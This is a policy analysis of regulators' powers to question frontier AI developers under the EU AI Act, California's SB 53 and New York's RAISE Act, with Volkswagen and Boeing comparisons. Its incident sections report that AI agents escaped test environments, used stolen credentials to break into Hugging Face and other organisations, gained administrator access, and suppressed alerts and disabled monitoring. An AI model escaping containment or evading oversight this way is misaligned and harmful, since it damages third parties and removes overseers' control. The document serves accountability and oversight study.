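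### Can a developer decline a "simple" request?

Agence Europe and Lawfare describe the duty to answer differently, but both are right because they refer to different articles of the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that, in a draft of the 2026 amendments, member states exempted AI providers from having to answer a "simple request". Lawfare wrote that providers who fail to respond face fines.

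Article 75a, which the amendments added, lets the AI Office ask for information "by simple request or by decision", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page. A company may decline a simple request, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, and the Office can then also fine it for an incomplete answer. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

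Article 75a applies only to AI products under the Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot built on its maker's own model. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the model may also come from another company in the same group, and there are exceptions, such as some systems provided by banks and police forces. Questions about the models themselves fall under Article 91, which has no option for voluntary requests. Under that article, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

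So OpenAI could decline a simple request about the ChatGPT app, but it would have to answer an Article 91 request about the underlying model. The Office should state which article it is using, especially when a question concerns both the app and the model.

### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the Office can evaluate a model itself. It may test whether a company complies when the information the Office received under Article 91 is "insufficient", or it may investigate large-scale risks from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Office must first consult the board on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

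Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, even if that exceeds the access the company gives its own employees. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Without that power, a developer could watch the tests and learn what the Commission was looking for.

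These powers are very strong, and no US state law on frontier AI grants anything like them. But the Office can use the first ground only if someone there recognises that an answer is insufficient. A reply with a confident summary and a good block rate may look sufficient to a lawyer. The second ground avoids this problem, though the Office still needs a reason to choose one model over another.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it finishes investigating, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer that answers slowly can therefore no longer count on releasing the model in the meantime.

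### Inspections and interviews

The Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only when it is investigating a product under Article 75a. That article also lets it order a company to keep its records. Articles 91 and 92 give it none of these powers over the maker of a model.

| Power | General-purpose models | Products under the Office's exclusive supervision |
|---|---|---|
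| Demand information | Yes, and the company must answer | By simple request, which the company may decline, or by binding decision |
| Examine the technology | Tests with access up to weights and source code | Orders for access and explanations |
| Inspect premises and question staff | No | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Order the company to keep records | Not in Articles 91 and 92 | Yes |
| Highest fine for misleading information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

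Most frontier developers sell products built on their own models, so the Office could in principle inspect them as makers of those products. Article 75a allows it to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models. The Office might therefore find evidence about a model while inspecting a chatbot. A developer would probably object that the Office was avoiding the limits of Article 91, and could cite a recital to the amendments, published on EUR-Lex, which says that the Office may not use its general powers over products to escape the limits on its specific ones. The recital deals with a different overlap, but the argument is similar, and the outcome is uncertain.

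A more practical obstacle is that the power to enter premises stops at the EU's borders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The Office can inspect remotely, but it can't enter a laboratory in California and ask an engineer why the team disconnected a monitor. For a question about a model, it has to send the company a written request for the engineer's emails.

### US state laws

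A state attorney general can ask the engineer that question directly. Attorneys general can usually subpoena documents or sworn testimony while they investigate a possible breach of consumer protection law, before they file a lawsuit. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena. The investigation must also be linked to unfair or deceptive business conduct, such as a misleading claim to customers that a product was safe.

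The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover letters to an agency.

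SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers less than it appears to because the law sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, although serious injuries count towards the 50 victims as well as deaths. If a company misstated how many small break-ins its models had committed, the attorney general would have to show that this was also misleading about catastrophic risk or about the company's framework. The law also leaves a gap for smaller developers, because the ban covers them but the penalty clause names only large ones.

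A developer also escapes liability if its statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If Anthropic had sincerely reported three break-ins after a careless search, good faith alone would not protect it. OpenAI could use the exemption in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that it sincerely and reasonably read its framework as not requiring the extra protections. A court can judge the wording, but it would need an expert to judge whether the tests of the model's autonomy gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for its statements.

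The incident rules have a high threshold too. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the law excludes this behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so the company could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report the break-in under SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed the bill by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm, adding the good-faith exemption and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million.

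New York took a similar approach. Its governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. New York has a shorter reporting deadline than California and, unlike California, requires large developers to register.

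| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement with contact and ownership details |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services |
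| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new state office enforces some provisions |

Large developers will share the department's costs of running the disclosure system, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for failing to file a disclosure at $1,000 a day. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that the new state office will be able to enforce some provisions itself. The version of the Act signed in December 2025 already allowed penalties for giving false information about incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

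The yearly independent audit under Illinois's SB 315 could give the state's attorney general a regular outside check on what a developer says about itself. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides such a check.

### Trade secrets, privilege and redaction

Trade secrets give a developer less protection from an agency than from the public. Article 91 has no exception for them. Under the July regulation, the European Commission must keep business secrets confidential, but it can require a company to justify its claim for each document or part of a document. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. Confidentiality mainly restricts whom the agency can show the records to. This handicaps an agency without its own specialists, because it can't simply send a run log to a professor. The outside experts it appoints must commit to confidentiality and maintain proper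 security.

Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 has no provision that lets the attorney general request the full version, so he would presumably need a subpoena. If he issues one within the five years, the document should still exist.

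Legal privilege offers stronger protection because it can keep material from the agency altogether. In the EU, it covers communication between a company and outside lawyers qualified there, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. A company that invokes it unlawfully risks a fine. US law generally also protects legal advice from in-house lawyers, so a developer may be able to withhold an in-house lawyer's review of an incident from New York regulators but not from EU regulators. In both the EU and the US, privilege protects the advice but not the facts, so a company can't make a run log privileged by sending it to its lawyer.

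### When the agency can't show that the law applies

To prove that it is entitled to information, an agency may need facts that it could get only by compelling the company to disclose them. Kwon and Casper (2026) describe this circular problem in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. It is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because no customers complain about them, no outside researchers test them and no competitors buy access. OpenAI's July test shows why such models matter, since one of the models involved was unreleased.

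EU law on models mostly depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market. A model can count as placed on the market without a public release if its maker builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that purely internal uses are exempt only if the model has no systemic risk. A coding assistant that a developer builds on its strongest unreleased model and gives to its own engineers could therefore fall under the AI Act.

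A company could dispute this in several ways. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, and the company's engineers may all be in California. The company may say it is still testing the model and has not built it into anything. Kwon and Casper point to another exemption, for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The company holds the facts that would settle each point.

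SB 53 expressly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Their frameworks must also explain how they review a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively". They also found that California and New York require summaries but not the evaluation data behind them. New York's registration will identify developers but not their models. A proposed federal law would go much further and let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would still have to know which company to ask.

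The problem is less serious for well-known companies. Article 91 allows questions about whether the *provider* complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already providers because of the models they sell in the EU, so the Commission can reasonably ask them whether they have other models that the Act covers. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so a company that hid one would break a separate rule. A company that has never released anything would be much harder to reach.

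In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to hand over payroll records for factories that it said the law did not cover. The US Supreme Court upheld the subpoena and left the question of coverage for later. The ruling concerned a federal agency, and states have their own rules on subpoenas, but a state attorney general can likewise argue that an AI developer must hand over records before anyone settles whether the law covers its model. She still needs some reason to suspect that the model exists.

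### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer gains G by misleading an agency, faces a penalty F if the agency finds out and expects this to happen with probability p. If it cares only about money, the penalty deters it only when

p × F > G

Suppose p, the chance that a misleading answer is penalized, is 10%. A $1 million penalty, the most California can impose for one violation, would then deter a company from misleading an agency only if it stood to gain less than $100,000. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is €900 million, which would deter it if the gain were below €90 million. Such a company takes in about €82 million a day, so the EU threshold is roughly one day's sales and the California threshold is less than two minutes' sales.

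These are upper limits. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the developer expected a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, the EU's threshold would fall to €9 million. In California, the attorney general could count several false statements as separate violations, which would raise F, and could add claims under other laws.

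Technical staff affect p because, to impose a fine, an agency has to look closely at the answer, recognise that it is misleading and prove at least negligence. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a p of 10%. If better engineers raised the chance of recognising a misleading answer from 40% to 80%, p would double to 20%, and the EU's fine would deter gains of up to €180 million. If nobody at the agency could read the logs and that chance fell to 4%, p would be 1%, and the fine would deter gains of only up to €9 million.

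Each extra percentage point of p therefore adds €9 million to the threshold in the EU but $10,000 in California. This suggests that technical staff do far more to deter misleading answers where fines are large. Even if California caught every misleading answer, a single $1 million penalty could not deter a developer that stood to gain $2 million by misleading the state. California's attorney general still needs technologists to find out what happened, but hiring them will not make SB 53's penalties a strong deterrent.

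An agency without engineers also gives developers a reason to mislead it instead of refusing to answer. Noticing a missing reply takes no technical expertise. In its investigation of the online marketplace Temu under a different EU law, for example, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that the company had failed to comply with several requests for information. Under Article 101, refusing to answer and misleading the Commission carry the same maximum fine, but a developer is almost certain to be caught if it refuses and has only a 10% chance of being caught if it misleads. A simple request gives the developer a reason to refuse instead, because refusing then carries no fine.

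The agency has time to discover a misleading answer, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. If a misleading answer had a 10% chance of coming to light in each of five years, it would have about a 41% chance over the whole period (1 − 0.9⁵). The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information. A later lawsuit or a disaffected employee may therefore expose an answer that nobody at the Office could test when it arrived. The long time limit helps only if the evidence survives and the developer's managers care about what happens in five years.

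### Reputation and private lawsuits

A large company that lied to a regulator might lose its customers' trust and face lawsuits, which could easily cost it more than $1 million. In California, reputation therefore probably deters lying more than the penalty does. But admitting something embarrassing also hurts a company's reputation, which is often why it wants to mislead the agency.

Suppose that disclosing a failed safeguard would cost a developer €1 billion in lost business. If the developer hides the failure and the truth comes out, it loses that €1 billion, another €1 billion because people no longer trust it, and €900 million in EU fines, for a total of €2.9 billion. Hiding the failure therefore has a lower expected cost than disclosing it if the chance of exposure is below about 34%. With a $1 million penalty instead of the EU fine, that threshold rises to about 50%. In this example,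 reputation is a strong deterrent only if the truth is fairly likely to come out.

A misleading answer may be more likely to be exposed than an agency's staffing suggests, because journalists, victims and employees can find things the agency misses. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion on its own network. But these people are much less likely to notice an inflated block rate or a narrow definition in a confidential letter.

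Private lawsuits have the same weakness. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, and the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 gave private parties no right to sue under it. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence after a break-in, and SB 53 leaves such duties in place. A victim with a good lawyer and a paid expert might examine the logs more thoroughly than a state office could. But someone has to suffer visible harm first, and the victim may never learn what the developer told the state, because California exempts developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests.

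## What happened when agencies questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026?

The public record shows only one important new fact obtained by the agencies that questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. California says OpenAI told its attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than the company had told the public. The European Commission may have learned more, but it has not published the companies' answers. No court has yet ruled that either company broke the law.

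### The July incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its agents, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Later accounts describe many agents, and California alleges that about 700 took part over about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that it had found three cases in which its own models had got into outside organisations.

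Both companies were testing their models at the time, so no customers saw what happened. The victims had some of the evidence, but most of it was in the developers' run logs.

### The EU's requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission before they publicly disclosed their AI incidents, and on 31 July Commission officials said the companies would supply more details, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. The companies could choose what to tell the Commission in these briefings because the AI Office had no power to demand documents until 2 August.

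The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) gives 24 August. The earlier date is much more likely to be right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model makers in the EU and followed the Office's supervision of them first-hand, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

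One set of requests went to makers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said these requests included questions about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks. Mondaq reports that these companies also had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

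The two sets need different staff. A paralegal can see whether a company has published a summary of its training data, though checking the summary's accuracy is harder. Judging whether a model can break out of a test environment takes engineers, and even they can get it wrong, as OpenAI's did in July.

Mätzler reports that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title is unfortunate because a company may decline a "simple request" about a finished product. But these requests concerned models, and makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their special duties. That fits Article 91 of the AI Act, which requires companies to answer. Each request states its legal basis, so recipients should know that they have to respond.

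On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified this independently. The formal requests were probably the ones from August, since the subjects match. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Virkkunen had confirmed the investigation of both companies in a speech in Dublin, but Constantin, who quotes the speech, writes that she named neither.

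If the Euronews report is right, someone at the Office noticed that something was missing from the companies' documents, which is what an agency without technical staff would find hardest. But this is only weak evidence of technical skill, because a lawyer with a checklist could also notice, for example, that a company had left out a required risk assessment. The Office has its safety unit to read the replies, and Punto Informatico reports that the Scientific Panel, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, will support it.

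Outsiders can't tell what the Commission learned or whether it changed anything. The Commission has not officially named the recipients of the safety questions. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings, so receiving one doesn't mean a company has broken any rule. The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, which could give it evidence that the companies did not select.

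### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models on the market and exempts research, so the Commission had no authority over the July tests. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official partly agreed, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

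This position is awkward because the rules would apply only once a model escapes, so they would not require a developer to build a secure test environment beforehand. The lawyers' reading is worse for the Commission. Developers sometimes test their strongest models with the usual filters switched off, as OpenAI did in July, and the Act would not apply even if such a model broke into a European company.

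The Commission can avoid much of this dispute by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic secure, evaluate and monitor the models they already sell in the EU. The July test included an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had customers, so it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act did not apply to Sol. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting safety incidents.

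The dispute therefore matters more for fining OpenAI than for questioning it. To fine the company for the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied to the test. OpenAI could also point out that the break-in happened before 2 August, when the Office gained its power to impose fines. If the Commission presses the official's interpretation, the two may well end up in court.

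### The letter from 15 states

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to OpenAI. They asked no questions, but they made it harder for evidence to disappear. They told the company to preserve its records, warned that a court could penalise it if it didn't, and demanded protection for employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct.

The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of internal test that had led to the break-in until it could show that it ran such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". They did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. An attorney general's office without engineers would have to accept the company's word or find an expert.

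There is also a good argument against stopping hacking tests, which developers run to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. If OpenAI had stopped them for months, it would have known less about its models, and so would any agency that questioned it. The states' request makes more sense as a demand for a better test environment than for fewer tests.

### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena on 20 August and announced it four days later. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office said it wanted to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contained 16 requests and gave the company 25 days, until 10 a.m. on 14 September, to answer them.

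About half the requests cover subjects from the August letter, some in nearly the same words. The state used OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical timeline to define the incident, and its footnotes cite Reuters and the same blog post, so Alabama was starting from public information and asking OpenAI for the rest. Two requests went well beyond Hugging Face, to all documents about other incidents in which OpenAI's models had used credentials they found or accessed computers without permission. A full answer would probably have included many of the losses of control that California later made public.

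As a legal document, the subpoena is thorough. If OpenAI doesn't know an answer, it must name whoever does. It must list every document it withholds as privileged, and identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Somebody at the company must swear that the search was complete and that the answers are "in no way misleading", and must attach a list of everyone who helped prepare them. Even if Alabama has nobody who can read a run log, it would then have the names of people to question. (The space for the notary's signature is preprinted with the year 2025, so the affidavit is evidently a standard form.)

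The instructions on electronic records are less suitable because they are written for emails and office files. OpenAI is to turn most documents into images, one per page, with no more than 1,000 in a folder, and deliver them with searchable text on a CD, DVD or hard drive. The required data fields include blind-copied recipients and the reminder time for calendar appointments. If each of the 17,000 actions that Hugging Face counted took up a page, OpenAI would deliver the log of the break-in as 17,000 images. An engineer would want data files that show which agent did what, when, and with which version of the software.

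OpenAI could supply some logs in a more useful form, because the subpoena requires it to preserve the functions of proprietary databases and include any instructions needed to read them. But the contact for questions about electronic records is the same assistant attorney general who receives the answers. Nothing in the subpoena suggests that Alabama had technical help, though it may have had some.

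On 16 September, two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, told CBS News that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". Knowles (2026) reports in *Katherine Robertson* that she wanted the company to be honest about what had gone wrong and how it would fix it, and that the state would then decide whether to take further legal action. Robertson had signed the subpoena and was also the Republican candidate for attorney general.

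This is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding something. Large companies often negotiate over a broad subpoena and deliver documents in instalments, and Alabama had asked for "all materials" on several large subjects. Robertson did not say which requests were still open or whether the state had learned anything new. She would need technical staff to judge whether the missing documents mattered, though not to notice that they were missing.

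### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a binding agreement with OpenAI that included security commitments. He signed it in 2025, when he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring. OpenAI had to have an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. Bonta could ask whether the committee had reviewed the two models before the July test and what it had concluded. His lawyers could read the minutes without an engineer, but judging the committee's conclusions would be harder.

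Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, though some reports date it to October. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that he had served it "yesterday", and *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026) dates that announcement to 1 October. The subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face case. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident and its response.

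Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Both claims rest on general state law rather than directly on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, though the Unfair Competition Law can cover breaches of other statutes.

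### More than 80 losses of control

California says in its complaint that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Pusateri neither confirms nor disputes the number in press reports of OpenAI's reply.

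This shows that an agency can get important information just by asking, even if it can't check the answer. But Bonta's office can say little about what the number means. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the cases, and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover both an agent that stole health records and one that posted on a website against instructions. Bonta's office nevertheless described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That wording slants the number by making the other cases sound more alike, and possibly more serious, than OpenAI's admission does.

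OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disagrees, pointing to an agent that hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI's statement may well be true, but a less severe incident can still be serious. To judge the other cases, the state needs to know what each agent accessed and took, how long it was loose, and how the company found out. It also needs the total number of test runs, since 80 failures in 1,000 runs would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million.

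The state would also want to know how many cases OpenAI missed, and it could make a rough estimate by comparing lists. Suppose outside researchers had found ten incidents and eight of them were among the 80 that OpenAI reported. (The ten and the eight are invented.) OpenAI would then have found about 80% of the incidents that others could detect, which suggests a total of about 100:

80 ÷ (8/10) = 100

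Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The true total would probably be higher than the estimate, because the incidents outsiders notice are likely also the easiest for OpenAI to find. But the method requires a list of incidents with dates and targets, and the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

### Did OpenAI obstruct California?

In a passage of its complaint that CyberScoop published and The Vanguard USA repeated, California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state says those messages contained only general descriptions of selected incidents. If that is right, the state's lawyers had seen almost none of the internal emails or run logs that would show what OpenAI knew.

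OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Pusateri said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent report it had commissioned, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't address the charge that the company withheld documents.

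Both accounts could be true. A company can brief an agency many times without handing over any logs, and a briefing leaves the agency with little it can check later. The figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI, and a company determined to tell the state nothing would hardly have volunteered it. 47 days is not long to answer a broad subpoena, but it should be enough to produce more than a few dozen messages.

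A lawyer can settle much of this dispute by comparing what the state demanded with what OpenAI delivered and asking the company to justify each redaction. That requires no knowledge of AI. The other allegations are more mixed:

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | It was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | Acknowledges the attack and calls it a "warning shot" | Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* |
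| Monitoring | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Admits it did not monitor agents in ways its own researchers considered important | The Vanguard USA; NPR |
| Agents inside OpenAI | They gained administrator access to critical internal systems | Reported in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | IBTimes UK; Associated Press |
| Public safety promises | They were deceptive | Says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July | Associated Press |
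| Employees | OpenAI discouraged them from speaking up about safety | No specific reply in its public statement | NPR |

OpenAI's admissions about monitoring help the state, but they don't prove that the company misled anyone. To show that, Bonta must compare what OpenAI promised with what it was doing at the time. His lawyers can find the promises on their own, but they will probably need an engineer to explain whether a test environment with a particular flaw still counted as "isolated", or whether OpenAI's existing monitoring could have caught the escape.

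OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and better controls on its agents. It presents these changes as its response to the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence that any agency's questions made a difference. The clearest effect of OpenAI's answer to California is that the state used it in a lawsuit. Other developers may decide to define "loss of control" more narrowly or give agencies fewer numbers. That would be risky, because a court case could later expose the fuller count.

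### What the lawsuit could bring out

The lawsuit gives California another way to get the records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". He said a judge could also order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. But an early settlement could end the case before the public, or even the state, sees much of the evidence.

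The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted every person who received a misleading safety promise, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices.

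These state actions all concern OpenAI, so they have revealed little about Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation that could reveal more, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. For now, the main questions to Anthropic about its three break-ins come from Brussels, and its answers are not public.

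## What do Volkswagen and Boeing show about regulators that rely on company answers?

The AI cases of 2026 are too recent for outsiders to compare the companies' answers with the full facts, but two older cases allow that comparison. Volkswagen hid software in its diesel cars that kept emissions low only during official tests, and Boeing gave the US aviation regulator a badly incomplete picture of the flight software involved in two crashes. Both companies' regulators had engineers. Volkswagen's regulators caught the company after a university tested its cars on the road, but Boeing's regulator did not properly understand the software until people had died.

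### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, asked for proposals to test diesel cars sold in the United States. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the work, the group wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could emit little nitrogen oxide, a common air pollutant. It was not looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the university received about $69,000 for the project.

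The engineers put a portable exhaust analyser in three cars and drove them over five routes in California. They also tested two of the cars at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, on rollers that let a car "drive" a standard test while standing still. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, gave these results:

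| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit on the five routes |
| C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly roads |

The report did not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that vehicles A and B were Volkswagens.

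Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, a gap that needed explaining. The road results did not prove that anybody had cheated, because the limit applied to the laboratory test and car C also far exceeded it on hills. Thompson and colleagues declined to generalise from three cars.

The university submitted its report on 15 May 2014, and CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen about the findings. According to the EPA's later notice of violation, the company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions over the following year. In December 2014, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software.

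CARB began testing the update in May 2015 and described the results in a letter to Volkswagen that September. The update had lowered emissions on the road somewhat, but they were still much too high, and the car now failed some of the laboratory tests as well. CARB's engineers then wrote their own test, which repeated one part of the standard test over and over, and found that emissions rose as the car kept running. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for these results. The two agencies made it clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without a better explanation.

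Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device", less than 16 months after the university's report and about nine months after the recall. The software recognised an official test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the cars, from model years 2009 to 2015, emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. The agency counted about 482,000 such cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

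The regulators moved faster the second time. They ran other Volkswagen models through unusual test cycles, and CARB (2015) told the company in a letter of 2 November that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines behaved the same way. Within weeks, according to CARB, the company conceded that the problem affected all its 3-litre diesels from 2009 to 2016.

### How Boeing's employees came to check the 737 MAX

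The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new type of American airliner before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. Under a system introduced in 2005, the FAA authorises companies to set up units of *designees*, employees who decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA is supposed to assess new and safety-critical features itself and review the designees' work according to risk. Regulators in other countries also delegate, which makes sense because the engineers who built an aircraft usually know it best.

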